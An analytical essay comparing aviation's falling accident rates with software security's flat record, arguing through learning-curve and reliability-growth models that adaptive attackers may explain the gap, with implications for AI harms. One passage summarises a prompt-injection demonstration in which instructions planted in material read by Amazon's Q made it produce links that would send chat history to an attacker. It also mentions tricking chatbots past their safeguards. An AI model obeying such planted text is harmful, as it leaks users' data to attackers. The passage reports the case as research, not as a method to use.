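# Do attackers explain why software did not become safer the way aviation did, and what would that mean for AI?

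## What would it mean for AI safety to follow aviation's record or software's?

Commercial aviation and computer software are two of the precedents people use when thinking about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen for more than fifty years, by a factor of about 39 on one count. Software has had no comparable decline in break-ins, data theft and extortion. One explanation is that nearly all air accidents come from weather, mechanical faults and human error, which do not change form in response to a repair, whereas people who attack software look for another way in when one is closed. If that explanation is right, which record AI can follow depends on where its harm comes from.

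### Exposure, base rates and learning curves

Safety statisticians measure harm relative to exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as flights, card transactions or hours of operation. Raw counts mislead because the amount of use changes. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 22% more departures in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, and a 60% lower rate of fatal accidents per departure. Together, these figures imply about half as many fatal accidents (1.22 × 0.40 ≈ 0.49), which matches Boeing's count. If the rate had not changed, there would have been 22% more fatal accidents.

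A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. That set is the reference class, which a forecaster chooses for its similarity to the case at hand, and the choice can affect the forecast more than any later calculation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk was about one in 80 million in the safest group of countries and 36.5 times higher, roughly one in 2.2 million, in the least safe group. All three are correct base rates for "a flight", each from a different reference class. A forecaster of AI harm must also choose a reference class, but with much less evidence.

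A learning curve is a steady fall in harm per unit of exposure as experience accumulates. The idea has an early root in aircraft factories, where Theodore Wright noticed in the 1930s that every doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula for costs, and it carries over to harm unchanged:

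$$Y = aX^{b}$$

Here X is cumulative experience, a is the harm per unit at the start, and b is a negative number. Each doubling of X multiplies Y by 2^b, which reduces it by a fraction 1 − 2^b. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, launch cost per kilogram falls by 0.34% for each 1% rise in the cumulative payload sent to space. So b is −0.34 and 2^b is about 0.79, which means each doubling of cumulative payload cut the cost by about 21%.

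The other common formula runs on the calendar:

$$Y = Y_0(1 - r)^{t}$$

Y₀ is the harm per unit in the starting year, r is the fraction by which it falls each year, and t is the number of years. Barnett estimates that the risk of death per boarding falls by about 7% a year. At that rate, about 48% of the risk remains after ten years (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), so the risk roughly halves each decade.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both formulas on the cost records of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data before a past date and compared its forecast with what followed. The per-doubling formula did best, with the per-year formula close behind. The results were close because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and at a steady growth rate each doubling takes the same number of years.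 The two formulas give different forecasts when someone applies a curve from a slow-growing industry to a fast-growing one. These tests also concerned cost, and harm may not change as regularly.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the shape of a learning curve from how often a learner meets each kind of situation and how reliably it masters and remembers each one. On that account, the curve mainly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. A curve borrowed from another field should therefore hold as long as situations keep arriving in roughly the same proportions. An attacker changes those proportions by seeking out the situations that the defender has not mastered.

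### Aviation's curve

MIT News gives Barnett's full series, which counts accidents and deliberate attacks together, whereas Boeing's leaves out hostile acts.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Other counts also show fatal accidents becoming rarer, but at different speeds. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by a little more than a third, compared with Boeing's 60%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of years and part from what each organisation counts. Boeing covers jets above 60,000 pounds, excluding those built in Russia, the former Soviet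 Union or China. IATA includes much lighter aircraft as well as turboprops, which have nearly four times the accident rate of jets. Boeing also omits, for now, the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, because its cause is still officially classified as "unknown". IATA's figures include the 241 deaths on board.

The numbers behind these rates are small. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025, and chance alone would move a count of that size by five or six in either direction. The drop from about sixty is too large to put down to luck, but a single bad year, such as 2025, is weak evidence of a trend. IATA recorded eight fatal accidents that year against a five-year average of six, and 394 deaths on board against an average of 198.

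Barnett's reasons for the long decline include collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of American regulators and accident investigators, though his paper concentrates on outcomes. The series shows that flying became safer, but not whether the absence of an adaptive opponent contributed.

### The hypothesis as two claims

Software has no comparable series. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) describes "the continuing success of attackers" and companies that disclose as little as the law allows about how a break-in happened. Boeing has published its accident count every year since 1969, while most victims of computer crime would rather not have their cases counted, so some of the contrast with aviation may come from software's worse records.

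The attacker explanation contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The accident claim is that where harm comes only from nature, chance and honest error, harm per unit of exposure falls as experience accumulates. An industry with decades of good records, plenty of exposure, no attackers and a flat or rising rate of harm would refute it. Aviation has come close to being such an example. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the fatal accident rate of US airlines stopped falling in the early 1990s, just as the industry expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. At a constant rate, crashes would have doubled too. The worldwide risk per boarding kept halving, so this looks like a pause. Several such pauses, or a much longer one, would be a serious problem for the claim. So would defenders explaining away every flat record by saying that the industry had not really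 tried to learn.

The attacker claim is that where attackers change method in response to each defence, harm per unit of exposure does not fall for long, however much experience the defenders gain. An activity under constant attack would refute this if its losses per unit of use fell for decades while the attackers kept trying and remained free to switch methods. The evidence that they were adapting must be independent of the losses, because otherwise anyone could defend the claim by assuming, after any decline, that the attackers had not tried hard to adapt.

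Security practitioners already argue along these lines. *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*, an essay in the newsletter Venture in Security, argues that gravity does not learn and that wearing a seat belt never sets off a new kind of crash, whereas a security control often opens a new path of attack. An academic paper, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), makes the argument more carefully. It describes accidental risks as fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so past frequencies are a usable guide, while attackers keep changing strategy, which makes historical estimates much less useful. Both works describe the mechanism, but neither measures the trend that a test would have to examine.

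The same newsletter also reports an observation that fits the attacker claim rather badly. Dug Song, who founded the security company Duo, says that a plane crashes the same way once or perhaps twice, while organisations suffer the same breach over and over. If the old method still works, attackers have had no need to adapt. Song complains that defenders do not learn, which would leave software's record poor even if attackers never tried anything new.

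### What the Harvard workshop left open

In 2021, Harvard's Belfer Center held a four-month online workshop where more than 70 experts considered a computer-security counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country. The proposal goes back to 1991. Knake and colleagues wrote the workshop's report, which they say does not represent a consensus.

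*Recurrent Issues and Themes*, a chapter of that report, puts "the intelligent adversary problem" first among the issues that the workshop could not resolve. An attacker complicates each stage of an investigation. Attackers hide, so the victim may never discover the incident, and they delete evidence. When investigators ask whether some defence would have prevented the break-in, they must also ask whether the intruder would have found another path, a question that hardly arises with a cracked turbine blade. Publishing the findings may lead attackers to change their tactics. Knake and colleagues note that adversaries may learn as much from an incident review as defenders do. The NTSB mostly avoids the problem because it hands the lead to the FBI when it suspects a deliberate act.

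The workshop's report adopts the working assumption that an intelligent adversary does not doom such a board. Its chapter on open issues notes that many attackers still exploit published flaws that already have a patch, and that medicine and finance face threats that adapt too. It also raises the possibility that a few professionals change their attacks constantly while most attackers reuse the same one for months or years. If so, a board's lessons would soon lose their value against the professionals but stay useful against everyone else, and the claim about attackers would be true of only part of the harm.

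Knake and colleagues also list differences between the industries that have nothing to do with attackers. Crashes kill people, including the pilots, which gives airlines a strong safety incentive that most software companies lack. Aviation is heavily regulated and computing largely is not. Venture in Security points out that every car of a given model works the same way, while every company's computer network is different, and the same contrast seems to hold between aircraft and networks. Any of these differences could produce a falling curve in one industry and a flat one in the other, and comparing the two industries cannot separate their effects from the effect of attackers. It would be better to compare accidents with attacks within a single industry, where more of these conditions are the same.

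### Accidents, misuse and attacks on AI

Proposals for AI often start from aviation's accident record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites DO-178, the standard for software on board aircraft, as proof that regulators can set verifiable safety thresholds for complex systems, because nobody has recorded a commercial crash due to a failure in software certified under it. That claim depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but acted on a faulty sensor reading. This kind of certification also covers only foreseeable conditions, and attackers look for conditions that designers did not foresee.

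How far the aviation model can carry over to AI depends on the kind of harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, and it is usually called a malfunction when an AI system causes it. Qi and colleagues give the example of lawyers who cited court cases that OpenAI's ChatGPT had made up. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when somebody has a chatbot write disinformation, and the system does what the user wants. In an attack on an AI system, the system is the target. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by the researcher Rehberger against Amazon's business assistant, Q. Instructions planted in material that Q read made it produce links that would send the chat history to the attacker if a user clicked on them.

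*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes mainly by intent, separating unintended harm from deliberate action. It uses "misuse" more loosely than the definition above, so the term can include bad medical advice that a model gives by mistake. A single event can also be both an attack and misuse, as when someone tricks a chatbot past its safeguards to get malicious code.

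The accident claim applies to malfunctions. The attacker claim applies to attacks and also to misuse, because a person can respond to a chatbot's refusal by rephrasing the request or trying another chatbot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise says only that staged deployment, safety testing and similar practices should greatly reduce the risk of accidents. It treats misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, as a separate kind of risk, which neither claim obviously covers.

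Even if AI's harm per use fell as aviation's did, total harm could still rise. If, for illustration, AI use doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold. If harm per use stayed level, total harm would also grow a thousandfold. If harm per use fell at aviation's rate of 7% a year, total harm would grow about five hundredfold, and at the rockets' rate of 21% per doubling of use, about a hundredfold. To keep total harm from rising, harm per use would have to halve with every doubling of use. Airlines reduced their total number of fatal accidents over the past decade, but their traffic grew by only 22%.

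## Why might a fix hold against chance but not against an attacker?

Engineers call the fall in a system's failure rate, as people find and repair its flaws in testing or in use, reliability growth. In the standard theory, failures per hour halve whenever total hours of use double. The theory does not include attackers, but an attacker who searched for flaws at random would find them at a rate that fell in the same way. Explaining why fixes stop working against attackers therefore requires more specific assumptions about how attackers behave.

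### The failure rate of a system under repair

Suppose a program contains N flaws, and ordinary use triggers flaw i at random moments, λᵢ times per hour on average. A flaw with λ = 0.001 causes a failure about once in 1,000 hours. Suppose too that engineers repair each flaw for good the first time it causes a failure. After D hours of testing and repair, the chance that flaw i has never shown itself, and so is still there, is e^(−λᵢD). Multiplying that chance by the flaw's rate gives its expected contribution to future failures. The sum of the contributions is the failure rate of the whole program:

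$$R(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i D}$$

After 1,000 hours, a flaw that causes a failure every 100 hours on average is almost certainly gone, and contributes about 0.0000005 failures per hour. One that causes a failure every 100,000 hours is almost certainly still there, but contributes only 0.00001 because it is triggered so rarely. A flaw that causes a failure every 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of remaining and contributes 0.00037, far more than the other two together.

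Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), turned this observation into a bound. The derivative of λe^(−λD) with respect to λ is e^(−λD)(1 − λD), which is zero at λ = 1/D. No flaw can therefore contribute more than 1/(eD), where e is about 2.718, and N flaws together cannot contribute more than

$$R(D) \le \frac{N}{eD}$$

A program that started with 100 flaws and has run for 10,000 hours should fail at most 0.0037 times per hour, or once in 272 hours, however often each individual flaw causes a failure. Calculating this limit requires an estimate only of N, the number of flaws the program started with.

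The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every flaw has the same rate, and that this rate happens to be 1/D. Real flaws differ enormously. Suppose there are equally many in each tenfold range of rates: as many that fail every 1,000 to 10,000 hours as every 10,000 to 100,000, and so on. After 1,000 hours of repair, the flaws that matter most are those that fail about every 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours those are gone, and the main culprits are equally numerous flaws that fail a tenth as often. The overall rate has fallen tenfold, so

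$$R(D) \approx \frac{k}{D}$$

where k is the number of flaws in each 2.7-fold range of rates. In the learning-curve formula Y = aX^b, this is b = −1. If the 100 flaws are spread evenly over five tenfold ranges, k is about 8.7, and the program fails about once in 1,150 hours after 10,000 hours of use. That is 4.2 times better than the bound.

Large programs do seem to behave this way. In the 1980s, the engineer Edward Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that failures declined in proportion to 1/D, much more slowly than the exponential decay of any single flaw. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain the pattern with mathematics from thermodynamics. Testing removes the flaws that often cause failures and never reaches those that almost never do. Over the wide range in between, the many exponentials add up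 to roughly k/D. Adams's measurements fit this at lower failure rates, but at higher rates the number of flaws varied more steeply than the theory predicts. A later paper, Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, starts from research suggesting that the logarithms of failure rates follow a bell curve, and derives a less pessimistic bound.

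The derivation assumes that repairs do not disturb other flaws, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that engineers fix each flaw at its first failure. Bishop and Bloomfield examined how the bound changes when these assumptions fail. If a flaw must cause d failures before anyone repairs it, the bound rises d-fold. According to Adams, IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them, which would make the bound eight times higher, but it would still fall as 1/D.

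A change in how people use the program is more serious. When users move into a mode nobody has tried, the flaws there have had no testing, and the failure rate jumps. Bishop and Bloomfield saw signs of this in records from a line of telephone switches. The time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the bound, then dropped after long use, apparently because new sites had set up their switches differently. They expect the average to settle once users have covered all the modes. That is reasonable for telephone customers, who don't look for new modes to make the switch fail.

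### Anderson's attacker and defender

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used similar reasoning in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to argue that attacking software is easier than defending it. He imagined a product like Windows 2000 with 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time between failures of 1,000,000,000 hours. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

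The expected number of flaws each man finds is hours × flaws ÷ mean time. His chance of finding one particular flaw is about hours ÷ mean time, as long as that ratio is small.

| After one year | Calculation | Result | Anderson's printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws Paddy finds | 1,000 × 10⁶ ÷ 10⁹ | 1 | 1 |
| Flaws Brian finds | 10⁷ × 10⁶ ÷ 10⁹ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that Brian has found Paddy's flaw | 10⁷ ÷ 10⁹ | 1% | 10% |

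Both of Brian's printed figures are ten times too high for the hours he has. They would be right for 100,000,000 hours a year, so a zero may be missing. The correct figures make Anderson's case stronger. Anderson writes that Brian will have found Paddy's flaw after ten years, by which time Paddy will have found nine more. At 1% a year, Brian's chance of having found it after ten years is only about 10%. He would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years, for an even chance.

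Anderson considers whether it helps Brian, the defender, if perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy, the attacker, would then find a security bug only once every hundred years, so he would need a hundred helpers to find one a year. Together they would work 100,000 hours a year, still a hundredth of Brian's total.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on Paddy's intentions. A clerk who used the same program for 1,000 hours a year would also run into about one flaw a year. Each flaw is so rare that Brian, with ten million hours, removes only 1% of them in his first year, which makes both the clerk's failures and Paddy's discoveries 1% rarer. The clerk only has to restart the machine when he hits a flaw, but Paddy can use one to get the list.

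### The same sum for the attacker

An attacker who tries inputs at random, in the same proportions as ordinary users, finds new flaws at the rate R(D). If he works ten times as fast, he finds them ten times as often, but each repair still cuts his rate by the same percentage as it cuts the rate of ordinary failures. On this model, a program made a hundred times less likely to crash would also take a hundred times as long to break into.

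Anderson's theorem on open and closed systems relies on a symmetry of this kind. People had long argued about whether publishing source code helps defenders, who can find and fix flaws more easily, or attackers, who can find and exploit them more easily. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), showed that under the standard assumptions it makes no difference. Suppose that keeping the code secret makes every flaw h times harder to find. Attackers then trigger flaw i at the rate λᵢ/h. If the defenders' testers worked under the same handicap, their D hours of testing removed only as many flaws as D/h hours would have done with the code in front of them. The attacker's rate of success is

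$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lambda_i}{h}\, e^{-\lambda_i D/h} \approx \frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{k}{D/h} = \frac{k}{D}$$

and h cancels out. (Anderson's printed version of the sum omits the λᵢ in front of the exponential, though his appendix includes it.) If h is 5, testers need 50 minutes to find a flaw that used to take 10, and so do attackers.

The cancellation depends on the 1/D law, and it fails in Anderson's own 2001 example. With h = 5, Paddy would find one flaw every five years and Brian would find 2,000 a year instead of 10,000. The 8,000 repairs Brian misses would have lowered Paddy's chances by less than 1%, so secrecy would help the defender a great deal. The results differ because the 1/D law describes software with flaws of every frequency, while the 2001 example has a vast number of equally rare ones.

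Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* compares its equivalence theorem to a result in economics, that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money under ideal conditions. The type matters a great deal in practice, and the theory is useful because it shows which conditions real auctions violate. Anderson's theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that vendors fix them immediately. He expects attackers to look for ways to break the equivalence.

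The attacker claim, that harm does not fall for long where attackers adapt, therefore does not follow merely from someone wanting the system to fail.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham describe an attacker who does violate these conditions. They study cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of two to five messages in which computers prove who they are or agree on a secret key. Researchers routinely found flaws in well-known protocols years after publication, even though programs that small ought to be easy to get right. Anderson and Needham blame an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare designing a protocol to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this Satan's computer and contrast it with Murphy's, which Schneier describes in his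 foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*, as one that must work despite random errors and mistakes.

In 1994 Martín Abadi noticed a flaw in a protocol that Denning and Sacco had published in 1982. Someone who received a message under the protocol could strip off its outer layer of encryption, encrypt the contents again for a third person, and pose as the original sender. Random errors would practically never produce that sequence of steps, so no amount of ordinary use would have exposed the flaw.

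In the model, this means that each flaw needs two rates. Let λᵢ be the rate at which ordinary use triggers flaw i, as before, and μᵢ the rate at which an attacker's chosen inputs trigger it. After D hours of ordinary use and repair, the attacker succeeds at the rate

$$A(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i e^{-\lambda_i D}$$

If the rate at which attackers trigger each flaw (μᵢ) is proportional to the rate at which ordinary users do (λᵢ), attacks decline in step with accidents. But a flaw that ordinary users trigger once in a billion hours might take a determined attacker only 100 hours to trigger. After a million hours of ordinary use, there is a 99.9% chance that such a flaw is still there, and the attacker still needs only 100 hours.

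### How attackers break the symmetry

Choosing unusual inputs is therefore the most direct way to break the link between use and safety. Brady and colleagues show that testing removes only the minimum number of bugs needed to pass the tests and leaves bugs outside the testers' focus untouched. They add that when software looks reliable to one team, someone else who tries it often quickly finds several important bugs. Anderson gives the example of the special cryptographic processors that banks had used for about 20 years to protect cash-machine PINs. Few outsiders had paid them any attention before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

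Unusual inputs alone would only delay the learning curve, though, because attacks are also a form of testing. If defenders noticed every successful attack and repaired the flaw behind it, hours of attack would reduce the flaws that attackers look for, just as hours of use reduce the others. For attacks to continue at the same rate, attackers would have to hide their successes or, as the attacker claim assumes, switch to another kind of input whenever one kind stopped working.

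Attackers also pick the most harmful flaw they can find, whereas accidents cause damage in proportion to how often they happen. Suppose a program has 100 equally common flaws, of which 90 do $1 of damage each time and 10 do $1,000. Removing 50 at random halves the expected damage from accidents. But an attacker who knows all the remaining flaws still has a $1,000 one available more than 99.9% of the time, because a random 50 will rarely include all ten. The damage he can do stays the same until all ten are gone, so defenders gain much more by fixing the most severe flaws first than by fixing flaws as they turn up.

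A successful attack can be repeated, whereas a cracked component brings down only the aircraft it is in. Anderson and Needham describe a criminal who found that he could change the account number on his own bank card to someone else's and withdraw their money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to others, and the frauds led to at least two trials before the bank changed its system. In pay television, a secret key extracted, possibly from a single card, could revive other cards that the broadcaster had switched off. Anderson and Needham say that attacks on satellite television cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

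If attackers reuse each discovery a fixed number of times, say 1,000, harm is 1,000 times higher but still falls as 1/D. Reuse flattens the curve only if the number of victims each discovery can reach grows with total use. This is plausible for popular software, where one flaw can expose every copy not yet updated.

Repairs can help attackers, who can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Many customers reasonably delay installing the fix because an update can stop a critical system from working. Anderson reports an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that, if flaws are independent and numerous, finding and fixing them may even do net harm. His reasoning is that updated software becomes barely harder to attack, while software that has not been updated becomes trivially easy to attack. A repair bulletin for a mechanical fault, by contrast, does not make metal fatigue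 faster. The harm from publishing software fixes would mostly disappear if every copy were updated at once, so it depends on slow updating as much as on attackers.

Attackers also work harder when there is more to gain. After Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Anderson also suggests that attackers pay more attention to Windows than to Linux, partly because a flaw in Windows gives them access to more machines. If attackers spend H hours a year searching, they find about H × k/D flaws a year. If H grows as fast as total use, that number stays level however many repairs defenders make.

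These behaviours are not equally common. Anderson and Needham report that, in surveys of banks and electricity meters, the great majority of security failures were due to opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. One meter system protected the amount of money on a prepayment token but not the price per unit, so people could make tokens that ran a meter almost for ever. Once engineers protect the price as well, the trick no longer works, and an opportunist who has no other trick is no more dangerous to the meter than chance is.

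### The honeymoon effect

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues tested a prediction that differs between the two kinds of flaw-finding. If discovery follows reliability growth, the easiest flaws turn up soon after release and later ones take progressively longer to find, whereas the first flaw could take the longest if discovery depends on attackers learning the system.

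They collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Linux, web browsers and server software, and matched them to more than 30,000 exploitable flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported flaw, which they called the honeymoon, with the time from the first flaw to the second.

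The honeymoon was longer than the following interval in 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. The median honeymoon lasted 110 days, and the median ratio of the honeymoon to the following interval was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases. A steady rate of discovery would make the honeymoon longer about half the time, and reliability growth would make it longer less than half the time, so the result goes against the standard model. The share varied from 49% of versions released in 2004 to 71% of those released in 2002.

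Another finding suggests that attackers' experience matters. Of the first flaws found in new versions, 77% had gone unnoticed in earlier versions, so they were evidently hard to find by chance. The ratio was almost twice as high for first flaws that came from new code as for those inherited from old code. Clark and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the old code speeds up discovery. They suggest that after a first flaw, attackers may know what to look for or have tools they can reuse, or others may take the flaw as a sign that the program is weak.

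The study calls for caution because it measures time in days, not hours of use. A new version has few users and attracts few attackers at first, so its first flaw could take longer to appear even if discovery were random. Versions of the same program also share code, and a single discovery can count as the first flaw of several versions, so the 700 cases are not independent. The published median ratios also fit together poorly. The ratio is 1.23 for open-source versions and 1.48 for closed-source ones, and the figure for all versions should normally lie between them but does not. Some versions also shipped with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical version had no honeymoon. The study is better evidence that flaws outlast years of ordinary use than that new software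 is safe for a while.

### New code and fixes that last

New code is another reason failure rates may stay flat, even without attackers. Every new feature brings flaws that haven't been through testing. Brady and colleagues show that new code will cause most of the failures in a program built mostly from well-tested parts. Anderson suggests that software may settle into a rough balance, where each round of new code offsets the gains from fixing bugs since the last. Accidents and attacks would then both stay level, so a flat record of attacks could reflect how quickly companies change their products. Attackers are a better explanation if accidental failures of the same kind of software have fallen while attacks have not.

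When a program reuses old code, that code has had years of testing and is the part safest from accidents. Clark and colleagues found that it was also the part attackers already knew.

Some fixes hold against attackers as well as chance because they do not depend on finding flaws one at a time. Anderson noted in 2001 that if half the security flaws in a program were stack overflows, in which too much input spills into memory that controls the program, a new compiler might remove them all. Removing them deletes whole groups of terms from the formula for A(D), including terms for flaws that neither users nor testers would have found. He also suggested making the part of the system that security depends on small enough for defenders to find all its bugs, but doubted that vendors would accept this because it would make applications harder to develop.

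Hardware login keys are a more recent example. The user proves possession of a registered device instead of typing a password that a fake website could steal. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), published by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports that Google introduced the keys for its staff around 2010. Google says that nobody has since broken into an employee's account by stealing login details in this way. The claim comes from the company itself and covers only one method of attack, and attackers could have turned to others. Still, it describes about fifteen years without a known success against people whom attackers had strong reason to target. According to APNIC, most large organisations still use passwords because switching disrupts older systems built around them. Since these organisations have not adopted the keys, their losses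 to stolen passwords are little evidence of whether the keys would become less effective over time.

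## What is a Red Queen race, and how does it show up in data?

A Red Queen race is a contest in which both sides keep improving and neither gains a lasting advantage. The biologist Leigh Van Valen used the name in 1973 to explain a pattern in fossils. He took it from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen runs as fast as she can to stay in one place. Other researchers have since applied the idea to wars and terrorism.

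### Van Valen's law

According to Zliobaite (2017), in *Do species age*, Van Valen had expected that the longer a species had existed, the more likely it was to die out. In the fossils, however, old and young species with similar ways of life had about the same chance of extinction at any moment, much as an old radioactive atom is no more likely to decay than a new one. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* quotes his conclusion that the probability of extinction is "effectively independent" of age.

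Statisticians call the chance that a survivor dies in the next unit of time the hazard. If the hazard is a constant h, the share of species still alive after time t is

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

and half of the survivors disappear in every period of length 0.69/h. On a logarithmic scale, as Frozen Evolution's *Extinctions, macroevolutionary trends* explains, the lifetimes form a roughly straight line. Ageing would make the hazard rise, and learning would make it fall. If it fell as k/t, like the failure rate of software under repair, the share of species alive at time t₀ that were still alive at a later time t would be (t₀/t)^k.

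Suppose a genus, a group of closely related species, has an even chance of surviving from its 10 millionth year to its 20 millionth. If it survives and its hazard is constant, it has an even chance of reaching 30 million years. If its hazard instead falls as 1/t, it has an even chance of reaching 40 million, because its chance of surviving each doubling of its age is the same. A long record is therefore a reason to expect a safer future only if the hazard falls with age, as it does under a learning curve.

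Van Valen's explanation was that a species' competitors, prey and parasites adapt as it does, so its improvements only keep it level with them. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, describes this as a decay that results from interactions among connected species.

A constant hazard does not prove that explanation, because random disasters that no species could adapt to would produce the same straight line. The line may not be straight either. *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) reports that in most intervals of the marine fossil record, older genera had a lower risk of extinction. Defenders of the law reply that older genera contain more species and live over wider areas, so individual species could still face a constant hazard.

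### Does the attacker have to be intelligent?

If species can run a Red Queen race without planning, attackers need not be clever to wear out a defence. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million happens to carry a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all but ten. If those ten double every hour and nothing else kills them, there are more than a billion again after 27 hours, nearly all of them resistant. Microbes can overcome a drug this way as long as they vary, some variants survive the drug, and the survivors reproduce.

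The attacker explanation should therefore distinguish threats that change in response to a fix from threats that do not. Infections belong with burglars in the first group, even though bacteria do not intend harm, and metal fatigue belongs in the second.

The attacker's intelligence still affects how hard the race is. If a second drug works independently and also fails against one bacterium in 100 million, only one in 10¹⁶ resists both. A population of a billion then has about a one in ten million chance of containing such a bacterium, which is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. A human attacker who faces two barriers can study each separately, buy a way past one of them, and read what the defenders have published. But adaptation defeats a fix only if there is a way past it within the attacker's reach, and that isn't true for every organism that mutates. The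 smallpox vaccine kept working until the disease was gone.

### The harm equation

A small model separates the things that attackers and defenders can change:

$$H = A \times s \times d$$

Total harm over some period is H = A × s × d, where A is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and d is the average damage per success. If defenders cut s by 20% each period and attackers raise it by 25%, then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and harm stays level as long as A and d don't change. After ten periods s would be where it started, although the defenders' improvements alone would have cut it to about 11% of its starting value and the attackers' alone would have multiplied it by about nine.

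Small changes in the attackers' rate of improvement upset this balance. If attackers raised s by 20% each period, harm would fall by 4% a period and be a third lower after ten periods. If they raised it by 30%, harm would be almost 50% higher after ten periods. A long flat record therefore requires either a coincidence or something that restores the balance when one side gets ahead. For example, companies may spend more on security when losses rise and less when they fall, while attackers try harder when their income drops.

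Attackers can also make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts, 10% succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $1 million. If they then make 5,000 attempts and 4% succeed, the damage is $2 million. Each attempt is 60% less likely to work, but total harm has doubled. If use of the system has tripled in the meantime, harm per unit of use has fallen by a third. A defender might quote the first figure, a victim the second and a safety statistician the third, and all three would be correct.

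Defences can change A as well as s. Airport screening may put people off hijacking altogether, but a burglar who gives up on one house may try the next, which moves the attempt without preventing it.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

The war in Iraq came close to being a real example of the equation. Garamone (2007), in *Organization Makes Progress Defeating IEDs*, reports a briefing by Montgomery Meigs, the retired general who led the Pentagon's office for countering improvised explosive devices, or IEDs. Meigs said insurgents were planting four to five times as many bombs per casualty as they had three and a half years earlier, while the number of Americans killed and wounded by the bombs had stayed about the same. In the equation, A had risen four- to fivefold, s × d had fallen to between a fifth and a quarter of its earlier value, and H had stayed about the same.

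A few months later, Danger Room's *"IED Defeat" Group* (2007) reported a slightly different version from an official of the same office, in which the number of bombs per casualty rose from about one to about six while attacks rose sixfold. Both versions come from an office that had a budget to defend. The count of bombs also rises when soldiers search better, which would make each bomb seem less effective even if nothing else had changed.

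Figures for an earlier period show a similar trend. Los Angeles Times' *Iraq at a glance* lists 5,607 roadside bombs in 2004 and 10,953 in 2005, an increase of 95%. Total American combat casualties, dead and wounded, fell 24%, from 8,703 to 6,617. Bombs caused only some of these casualties, so the figures don't give an exact number of casualties per bomb, but that number very likely fell.

StrategyPage (2010), a private military website that gives no source for its numbers, reports 48 bombs planted per soldier killed in Iraq in 2006, 49 in 2007 and 79 in 2008. It reports about 30 in Afghanistan in 2010, and attributes the difference mainly to foreign troops being on the offensive in places that nobody had cleared. The same weapon can therefore work much better when the defenders' activity changes, even if neither side has learned anything.

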